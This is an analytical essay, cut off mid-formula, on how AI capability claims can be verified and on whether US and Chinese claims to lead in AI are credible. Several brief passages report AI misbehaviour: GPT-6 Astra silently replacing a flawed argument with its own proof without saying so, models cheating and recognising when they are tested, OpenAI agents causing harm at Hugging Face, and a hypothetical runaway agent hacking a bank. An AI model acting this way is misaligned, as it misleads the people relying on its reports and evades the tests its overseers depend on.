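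Anyone can run the checker on a Lean proof, but a reader also has to check that the Lean statement matches the theorem OpenAI says it proved. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed this for the whole collection. Checking the match is fairly easy for the best-known result, about where the Riemann zeta function can be zero, because the Lean statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function.

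A paper's argument can be wrong even when the paper comes with a valid Lean proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to translate the argument into Lean. The argument wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0, where the true value is 1. Astra wrote a different, correct proof without saying so. Lean accepted that proof, which showed that the theorem was true but not that the original argument worked.

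Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, published in September. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five and so proves slightly less. They don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. A rival laboratory that only wants to know whether OpenAI can solve such problems can rely on the Lean proof, but a mathematician who wants to learn from the paper still has to read it critically.

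### Testing a released model

Once a company has released a model, its rivals can test it with their own questions. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same score as the model it replaced and five points below Anthropic's Fable 5.1. On one of the firm's tests of factual knowledge, Astra's rate of false answers was 51%, down from 92% for the earlier model, but Astra did worse than that model on several other tasks. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* called the gains "real but narrow".

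Outsiders can only test the version on sale. The public version of Astra refuses most forbidden hacking requests, so an ordinary customer couldn't check the ability behind its Critical rating. A company can also change a model that runs on its own computers, so test results from September may not apply to the model customers are using in November.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, runs the official tests itself on games it hasn't published. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of scores for Astra, which differ because of the *test harness*, the software and rules through which a model takes a test.

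| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, for $40,705 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, for $38,166 | 98.0%, for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2%, for $49,791 | 96.7%, for $23,457 |

In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so Astra didn't have to repeat work it had already done. Astra did better with no extra reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

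Both scores are genuine. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the adapter to test what a model can do with its maker's own tools. A customer who can use those tools may reasonably care more about the 99.9% score.

Many reports, including The Next Web's, misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken the test in the standard harness. Astra's like-for-like score was 62.7%. OpenAI knew how much the harness mattered, because in July it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about Sol. If the same settings had tripled the 7.8%, Sol would have scored about 23%.

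A rival that believed the wrong comparison would overestimate how much OpenAI's model had improved. A better harness is much easier to copy than a better model. According to The Next Web, Astra's adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, and Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness Nvidia built.

### Scores that the developer reports

OpenAI changed several numbers in its launch post after publishing it. According to The Next Web, Fortune compared archived copies and found that Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test was first listed as 4.2%, then as 2% that afternoon, and later as 4.2% again. Fable 5.1's listed score on a mathematics test went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the version of the model, its harness and the run.

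That may be true, but outsiders couldn't tell, because OpenAI hadn't published how many questions the test of false statements had. With 500 questions, chance could easily move a rate of 4.2% by nearly 2 points in either direction. With 5,000, chance would seldom move it by more than about half a point, so it would be an unlikely explanation for a drop to 2%.

### Claims about models and work that outsiders can't see

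International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI said an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing mathematical problems, but didn't say which. Mathematicians had almost nothing to check until OpenAI released papers in October. On October 26 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a firm mathematical foundation. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. This precaution is sensible, but it gives OpenAI publicity before anyone outside the committee can look for mistakes.

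Anthropic's claim in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development is even harder to check. The figure counts work that Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic put it at under 1% in February. The company acknowledged that it used its own models to rate the work.

If Claude really led 15% of the work, a rating model that correctly labelled 90% of those cases but mislabelled 15% of the rest would produce a figure of about 26%. The same error rates would have produced a figure of at least 15% in February, so the low February figure is evidence against such a simple error. But the error could have grown over time if more of the work became hard to classify. An outsider would need the original records, or a good sample of them, to find out.

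A rival could misread even accurate ratings. If Claude led 26 of 100 tasks, but most of those 26 were short, it might have led only a tenth of the work measured in hours.

### Reporting the successes

A company can mislead people with true results by choosing which ones to publish. In August, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from Astra and provided a Lean proof for each (OpenAI, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). Willison (2026) noticed that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success. At $2,000 an attempt, each solution would have cost $4,000 if OpenAI had tried 20 problems, but $200,000 if it had tried 1,000.

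OpenAI disclosed more in October, when it said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. The 372 in the collection are about 9% of them, well below the 45% success rate that Leech and colleagues attribute to an earlier announcement. But OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so the model may have solved more than 372. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The failures would show which areas of mathematics the model is bad at.

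Letting someone else choose the problems can limit this kind of selection. In February, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten questions in First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians, and shared the model's attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). OpenAI warned that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

Companies can also test several versions of a model privately and choose which score to make public. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high.

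New votes after a release would gradually correct for luck, but not for picking the version that voters happened to like best. Meta advertised the second-place ranking of an experimental version of Llama 4, but the version that people could download came 32nd when the Arena tested it. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged its results, according to The Next Web.

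Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open models shared about 30%. In their experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a similar test from 23.5% to 49.9%. The gain came from training on that kind of question, so it might not carry over to other tasks. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said they had been open about allowing private tests.

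### Questions the model has seen, and tests that are wrong

A model may do well on a test because its training data included some of the questions. Suppose the data included 30 of the test's 100 questions, and the model gets 95% of those right but only 50% of the others. It scores 63.5%, and a rival that doesn't know about this will overestimate how well the model would do on new problems.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests models on open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. If somebody solves a problem before a later model's training data ends, that model may have seen the solution. Epoch can partly correct for this by dropping the problem and comparing all the models on the rest. Keeping questions hidden also helps, but not perfectly, because a tester has to send them to the company's computers when the model takes the test.

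The test itself may be faulty. SWE-bench asks models to fix real software bugs and marks their fixes with automatic tests. OpenAI had programmers review 1,699 of its problems in 2024 and threw out 68% of them. The 500 that OpenAI kept became SWE-bench Verified, which most AI companies then used to advertise their coding models. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of those 500, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. A test might, for example, require a function name that the problem never mentioned.

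The faulty tests affect about 82 problems, so a model that fixed every bug could still lose up to 16 points. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that has memorised the original repair may supply the name a test requires, which a model working out its own repair has not seen. A higher score may therefore show only that a model has memorised more. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

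### Who made the discovery?

Even when a result is real, people can disagree about who deserves credit for it. Anthropic said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 23, 2026) that Claude had made the discovery with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* that about 950 Claude agents had searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and selected 20 for closer study. One agent noticed short repeated stretches of DNA beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria.

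The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic acknowledged earlier studies had identified the enzyme. The company claimed only that Claude seemed to be the first to recognise important features of the system around it. Anthropic didn't know what the system does, and other scientists hadn't yet reviewed the work. Amodei also said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

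A researcher at the University of Copenhagen then said his group had studied the system for four years and had been sharing its research with Claude. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his view that Anthropic's finding matched his group's work.

Other laboratories can check whether the system is real by looking for the repeated DNA. The Copenhagen group's dated files could show when it found the system. Neither check would show whether Claude had used the group's work. That depends on what the group told Claude, whether Anthropic trained a later model on those conversations, and whether the agents could have found the pattern without them. Anthropic holds most of the evidence on these questions.

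Whether Claude found the system without help matters to rivals as well as to the Copenhagen group. If it did, it could probably find others. If it reproduced something a user had told it, the result is much weaker evidence that AI can speed up biology.

OpenAI faces a similar dispute over its Navier–Stokes solution. Infobae reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians working on the problem, accused the company of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies this. The Lean proof can't resolve the dispute, because it would be valid whoever had the idea.

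### Publishing a hash

Researchers can protect themselves in disputes over who was first by establishing the date of a result before they reveal it. In 1610 Galileo sent Johannes Kepler a scrambled sentence about his observations of Saturn, so that he could later prove he had made the observations first. The scrambling hid the result from Kepler, who rearranged the letters wrongly and thought Galileo had discovered two moons of Mars.

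A laboratory can keep a result secret and later prove that it had the file by a certain date. It does this with a *hash function*, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The laboratory adds a long random number to the file containing its result, calculates the hash and publishes it somewhere with a date the laboratory can't alter. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. When the laboratory later releases the file and the random number, anyone can repeat the calculation, and the hash won't match if even a comma has changed.

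The random number matters when the secret is easy to guess. A test score between 0 and 100, given to one decimal place, has only 1,001 possible values, so a rival could hash them all and see which one matched.

Publishing a hash takes almost no effort and gives rivals no technical help. But it shows only that the file existed by a certain date, not that the result in it is true. A laboratory could also publish hashes of several contradictory predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. A hash from the Copenhagen group would have proved what the group knew and when, but not how Claude had reached the same idea. If OpenAI had published a hash of its Yang–Mills proof in October, readers could later check whether the company had changed the proof during the review.

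### Proving a score without showing the model

A company may want to prove that a secret model achieved a certain score. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a mathematical way to show that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. In this case the secret numbers are the model's *weights*, which training adjusts and which determine how the model behaves. The process would work like this:

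1. The company publishes a hash, or a similar commitment, that fixes the weights.
2. An outside tester chooses the questions. Because the weights are already fixed, the company can't train the model on them.
3. The company runs the model and produces its answers, along with a proof that they came from those weights.
4. The tester checks the proof and marks the answers.

The proof turns the model's calculation into a very large set of equations that all hold only if the company did the calculation correctly. The tester checks random combinations of them, and the method disguises the numbers so that the checks don't reveal the weights. If each check had only a 50% chance of exposing a false calculation, 40 checks would all miss it less than once in a trillion times.

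Proving that a model produced an answer takes far more computing than running the model. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports needing up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 1,000 answers would take more than ten days, and the leading models are probably much larger and write much longer answers. A company could reduce the computing needed by committing to all its answers and then proving only 20 that the tester picks at random. If it had faked 10% of the answers, the tester would have an 88% chance of catching at least one.

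The proof would also have to cover the harness, or the company could use it to give the model extra help. It wouldn't show how many other models the company had tried first, or whether customers would get the tested model. It also wouldn't help check the 26% figure, because deciding whether Claude "leads" a piece of work takes judgment.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders probably need someone inside an AI company to check claims about its internal work. An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company but for another organisation, with access to unreleased models and internal records. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to host such evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

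To check the 26% figure, an evaluator would first need a complete list of Anthropic's research work, so that the company couldn't leave out awkward cases. The evaluator would then pick items at random, read the records and decide who led each one. A sample of 200 would give an answer accurate to within about 6 percentage points, enough to tell 26% from 15%. The evaluator could publish the result without describing any of the research.

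Outside evaluation is expensive, as Anthropic's reported $1 billion contract with Accenture suggests. Readers also have to trust the evaluator, who may depend on the company for money and future access. A company's promise to admit evaluators does little to reassure readers if the company can decide which records they see or stop them from publishing. But the company has good reason to restrict what evaluators see, because they might take what they learn to a competitor.

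### What checking gives away

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) examines the same difficulty between states. A state will limit its weapons only if it can verify that its rival is doing the same, but inspections may reveal weaknesses that make the rival easier to attack. An agreement is possible only if some form of inspection can expose cheating without putting the inspected state in too much danger. Coe and Vaynman find this worry about revealing weaknesses in the Iraqi leadership's discussions of inspections after the 1991 Gulf War.

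Suppose a laboratory values being believed at 10, and its rival will accept a claim only after a check that would catch at least 90% of lies. Testing through the ordinary customer interface would catch 50% of lies and reveal secrets worth 1 to the laboratory. Full access to the laboratory's code and records would catch 95% but reveal secrets worth 15. The rival won't accept the first check, and the laboratory won't offer the second because it would lose more than it gained, so the claim goes unverified even if it is true. Both would accept a new method that caught 90% of lies and revealed secrets worth 4.

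Checking a claim probably exposes more technical secrets in AI than it did with missiles. The United States could count Soviet launchers by satellite without learning how to build one, but an inspector who reads a laboratory's training code may quickly learn a valuable method.

For now, the people who test AI models before release mostly have too little access. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that, according to some testers, companies now give them days instead of weeks. Testers often share a single connection to the model, with a usage limit. If a tester has time for only 40 attempts at a task and sees no dangerous behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. If the tester saw none in 280 attempts, the rate would probably be no more than about 1%.

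Good tests are also becoming expensive. EquiStamp, a testing company, wanted to build a hacking test from serious unpublished flaws, but each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, and the company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Models are also harder to test because they increasingly cheat and recognise when they are being tested.

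Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on the companies' "good side" because access is voluntary. A tester who publishes an embarrassing result might not get the next model. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, wants outsiders to test models during training because a model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Companies would then have to show testers their unfinished models, which they have the most reason to hide from rivals.

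## How far can national claims to lead in AI be believed?

Outside testers can examine one company's model, but a government's claim to lead in AI is about a whole country. Governments seldom say whether they mean the best model, the most chips, the lowest prices or the most users, and a country can be ahead on one of these and behind on another.

Governments have good reasons to claim the lead in AI. Allies and investors may prefer to back the likely winner, and an enemy may be slower to challenge it. A leader can also hope to set the rules. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he didn't think there would be AI talks with China if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He planned to start from American practices and values and "roll those out to the world".

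Some people gain by saying that their own country is losing. Officials may want bigger budgets or tighter export controls, and companies may want lighter rules. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI said that America's lead is "not wide and is narrowing", and asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted material. That November Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the Financial Times that China was "going to win the AI race", partly because of its looser regulation and cheaper energy. He soon softened this, saying that China was "nanoseconds behind".

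American politicians described the country's position in AI differently within days of each other in November 2026. At a summit in Shenzhen, President Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence, his preferred term for AI (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026). On November 20, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models were close to the frontier and already widely used across the American economy. It also found that the United States had no competitive *open-weight* model, one that anyone can download and run. Both claims can be true, since Trump could have meant the best models and the committee meant cheap ones. But the committee was also asking for new measures, including support for an American open-weight alternative.

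Chinese leaders also describe their country's progress differently depending on their purpose. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, that China's AI had made great progress but still had weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies. That June the party's newspaper, People's Daily, quoted Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, as saying that his company's chips were a generation behind America's. In his New Year address for 2026, Xi praised China's AI models and its breakthroughs in chips. The first two statements supported a call for more effort, while the third was for a national celebration.

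Critics in the United States and China have pointed out that warnings about Chinese AI can serve the interests of those who issue them. David Sacks, the White House adviser, argued in July 2026 that the push to restrict Chinese models mainly benefited OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. In Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026), the Chinese editors who introduced an American think tank's report called its security warnings a way of lobbying for action against China.

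An admission that hurts the speaker is more believable than a claim that helps them. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it said the model was weaker overall than the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But customers could soon have found this out, so Moonshot lost little by admitting it.

### Huawei's phone

On August 29, 2023, Huawei began selling its Mate 60 Pro phone without a launch event. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department ran the export controls meant to keep advanced chips from Huawei, was visiting China at the time. Chinese internet users joked that she was the phone's brand ambassador. The timing looked deliberate, but it could have been a coincidence.

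Huawei didn't say who had made the phone's processor, but anyone could buy the phone and take it apart. TechInsights, a chip analysis firm, did so for Bloomberg and found that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had made the processor with a 7-nanometre process, a generation of manufacturing that a Taiwanese company had introduced in 2018. American controls had aimed to hold Chinese factories at about 14 nanometres. TechInsights had already found a simpler 7-nanometre chip from SMIC in 2022, so the phone mainly showed that SMIC could now make a complicated one.

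Taking a phone apart couldn't show how many such chips SMIC could make, or at what cost. Suppose a silicon wafer has room for 600 processors. A good factory might get 540 working ones from it and a struggling factory 180, but a phone with a processor from either would look the same inside. Raimondo told Congress that September that she had no evidence SMIC could make the chips "at scale". She had reason to hope it couldn't, since large-scale production would make her controls look weak. Huawei shipped nearly 12 million phones in China in the first quarter of 2024, according to the research firm Canalys. Not all of them had the new processor, but the figure suggests that SMIC was making far more than a few samples.

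The US government played down Huawei's phone while tightening export controls. In October 2023 the Commerce Department restricted exports of more AI chips and chipmaking equipment, although it had been preparing those rules before the phone appeared. In April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said on television that the phone's chip was years behind American ones, and the next month her department revoked licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei.

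The phone was even weaker evidence about AI, because AI chips are much larger and a defect is more likely to spoil one. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official then in charge of export controls, estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He warned Congress not to take comfort from this because China was catching up fast.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model designed to reason through problems, on January 20, 2025. Many news reports said it had cost less than $6 million. The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on an earlier model, V3, which the company had published almost a month before and then used as the basis for R1. The calculation was

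2.788 million chip-hours × $2 an hour = $5.576 million

DeepSeek stated that its cost figure for V3 covered only the model's official training and left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out staff costs and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. It assumed a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia chips, which would have cost about $61 million to buy at $30,000 each.

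Outsiders could check whether the reported 2.788 million chip-hours were plausible. Training takes roughly six calculations per active weight for each token of text. V3 used 37 billion weights at a time and, according to DeepSeek, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. To finish in the reported chip-hours, each chip had to average about 330 trillion calculations a second, a quite achievable rate that is roughly a third of the chip's rated speed for the usual kind of training arithmetic. DeepSeek's figure was believable for what it covered, and people went wrong mostly by comparing it with the billions that American companies were spending on everything.

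On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing about $589 billion in market value, as investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips. The cost of V3 was already public by then, but R1's performance was new, and DeepSeek's app had just reached the top of Apple's American download chart. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

Later that month Dario Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a comparable American model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By that measure DeepSeek's training was several times cheaper, not hundreds of times. Amodei ran a competitor and was arguing for stricter export controls, so he had reason to play down the achievement. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the servers available to DeepSeek and its parent company had cost about $1.6 billion. In September 2025 DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into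 R1 had taken another $294,000 of computing, which is also easy to mistake for the cost of the whole model.

A model that cost little to train isn't necessarily cheap to use. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an early analysis that found DeepSeek's R1 could rival OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. But in September 2025 the US Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared the cost of whole tasks and found that one American model did them for 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model.

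R1's effect on customers is also disputed. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody did economically valuable work with R1. That is probably an exaggeration, since CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

### How large is the gap?

In 2026 several organisations compared leading Chinese or open-weight models with the best American models or the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The table draws on CAISI (2026), Epoch AI (2026), *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

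| Source and date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models on nine tests | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | Open-weight and closed models from any country | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against closed models at hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 and closed models at hacking | 6–7 months |
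| The Business Times, October | The best Chinese and American scores on LiveBench | 3% |
| Tom's Hardware, November | The best Chinese and American public models on the Artificial Analysis index | 47 points against 65 |

CAISI combined its tests into a scale on which every additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

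V4 Pro was only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose. It scored 90% on a well-known set of science questions, against 91% for Opus 4.6, but only 44% against 60% on a private programming test. *How far behind are open models* similarly found that public tests understated the gap between open and closed models by almost half. It also warned that private tests may overstate the gap, since testers often run Chinese models through outside providers that can make them perform worse.

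Epoch's four-month figure doesn't compare countries. The leading open-weight models were mostly Chinese, but Alibaba offers some of its models only through its own service, and OpenAI and Google have released open-weight models. The estimates are also imprecise. Kimi K2.6 scored about 152 on Epoch's index, with an uncertainty range of 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 (150) and GPT-5.5 (158).

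UK AISI tested only hacking. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier, but on longer attacks against simulated networks it matched one from nearly seven months earlier. Open models had trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. UK AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, and Kimi K3 hadn't done so in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos Preview had completed, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

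A 3% gap in benchmark scores may be about as large as a lag of several months. On LiveBench, Anthropic's best model scored 83.4 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, which is only about 3% lower, but DeepSeek's model missed about 14% more points than Anthropic's. The measured lag also depends on the date. If Chinese models are four months behind at release and a new one appears every three months, the lag grows to seven months just before each new release. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth in one ranking in about two months.

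All of these tests used models that the public could obtain. To estimate the gap between what the two countries' developers really have, an analyst would need

gap between released models + time Americans hold back their best − time the Chinese hold back theirs

If public American models are seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and American companies hold models back for five months and Chinese companies for one, the real gap is eleven months. If the delays are reversed, it is three. Military systems are even harder to compare because their performance also depends on secret data, weapons and training, so a country with a worse chatbot could have a better targeting system.

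### When the tester is a rival government

The Commerce Department used CAISI's 2025 test of DeepSeek to boast about American AI. Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Chinese companies had reason to suspect that the department would choose tests that supported this message.

CAISI's later work gives some reason to trust it. It chose its tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its setup. It also reported that V4 Pro cost less than the closest American model on five of seven tests, an inconvenient finding for a government promoting American AI. Because V4 Pro is open-weight, others can repeat CAISI's public tests, though not its private ones. Britain's results on hacking also show China behind, but Britain is an American ally, so its agreement is weaker evidence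 than China's would be.

A government can also decide which results to publish. In June 2026 officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The joint report on Kimi K3 still came out in July. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that by November the unit, now under a new name, had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) says its staff were reporting informally to the White House. Even accurate results can mislead if officials release only some of them, just as when a company reports only its successes.

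### Does talk of a race make one worse?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describe three dangers. Talking about AI as a race could discourage cooperation and careful debate even if nobody was racing yet. A real race could lead developers to neglect safety and governments to fight. The winner might also have far too much power. They would prefer leaders to describe AI as a shared project that benefits everyone. Their case rests mostly on reasoning and historical comparison, because it is hard to measure how a speech affected a rival's research.

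The best reply to critics of race rhetoric is that China would probably have competed even if speeches in Washington had been more modest. It announced in 2017 that it aimed to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States needs a large lead partly for safety, because only a country that is well ahead can slow down at a dangerous moment without being overtaken. On this view, warning the public about China helps protect the lead that makes caution possible.

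This is a good argument for taking competition seriously, but not for exaggerating how close the rival is. If an American laboratory is eight months ahead, a two-month delay for safety tests still leaves it six months ahead. If its leaders believe DeepSeek's figure of two months, the same delay seems to use up the whole lead, and they may skip the tests. The supposed missile gap of the late 1950s had a similar effect on American weapons programmes.

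### What Washington and Beijing have agreed to share

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both. The Greek technology magazine InfoCom (2026) pointed out that the White House didn't say which incidents would count or what information the two sides would exchange.

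On November 10 Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Exchanging test methods would be useful, but it wouldn't tell either side how the other's models had scored. At the Shenzhen summit nine days later, both governments promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent also said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither account mentions a way to check this.

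The warning channel could reveal more about capabilities than the talks do. If China reported that a runaway agent had broken into a bank through an unknown software flaw, American officials would learn that a Chinese model could find such flaws. Beijing might therefore delay the warning or leave out details that would help American banks defend themselves. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on when to notify each other. He thinks that the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that its survival would depend on how well both sides protect sensitive information.

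## Does knowing each other's progress make a race safer?

The United States and China could each learn more about the other's AI through the incident channel between their governments. This could help both to slow down, but they could also learn that they are nearly tied, which is when each has the most to gain from skimping on safety.

### When safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which AI teams trade safety for speed. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, extended the model. Their formulas for two racers include the original model as a special case.

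Suppose two teams each have a capability between 0 and 180 points, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 100 and gives up one point of performance for every point of safety. The team with the higher performance wins and uses the technology. If its safety level is 60, the technology has a 60% chance of working and a 40% chance of causing a disaster that hits both teams. Each team values its own success at 100, its rival's success at 10 and a disaster at 0.

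If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 100. Cutting it to 99 would raise a team's chance of winning by about 0.56 percentage points. Since winning is worth 90 more than letting the rival win, this would raise the team's expected payoff by 0.5. But the cut would also add a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.5.

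If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at that capability divided by 1.9. A team with a capability of 150 chooses a safety level of 79, because it will probably win anyway, while a team with a capability of 60 chooses only 32.

If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. With a lead of 30, the leader might prefer a level of 50, but the follower could then win by cutting its own level to just below 20. That would be worth almost 20 to the follower, compared with 5 for letting the leader win. The leader therefore has to cut its level to 33. The follower would then need a level below 3.3 to win, which is worth no more to it than letting the leader win. In general, the leader chooses a level equal to its lead divided by 0.9, up to a maximum of 100.

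This table gives the risk of disaster for a team at 150 and three possible rivals, and the average over all pairs.

| Capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 150 and 150 | 21% | 100% |
| 150 and 120 | 21% | 67% |
| 150 and 60 | 21% | 0% |
| Average over all pairs | 37% | 42% |

Public knowledge makes the race safe when the teams are far apart and extremely dangerous when they are close. Here it raises the average risk, but that depends on how widely capabilities vary. If they ranged only from 0 to 100, the average risk would be 65% when each team knew only its own capability and 63% when both were public. The two risks are equal when the range is about 144 points wide.

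The race is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's progress, including their own, but this finding has little practical use. A laboratory can hardly avoid learning something about its own progress, and Emery-Xu and colleagues treat complete ignorance as a lower limit on what real racers know.

### How much a small lead matters

In the version so far, the team with the better performance always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. They call a race more *decisive* when a small lead in performance gives a bigger advantage. If *k* is a racer's performance, *j* is its rival's and *m* is the decisiveness, the racer's chance of winning is

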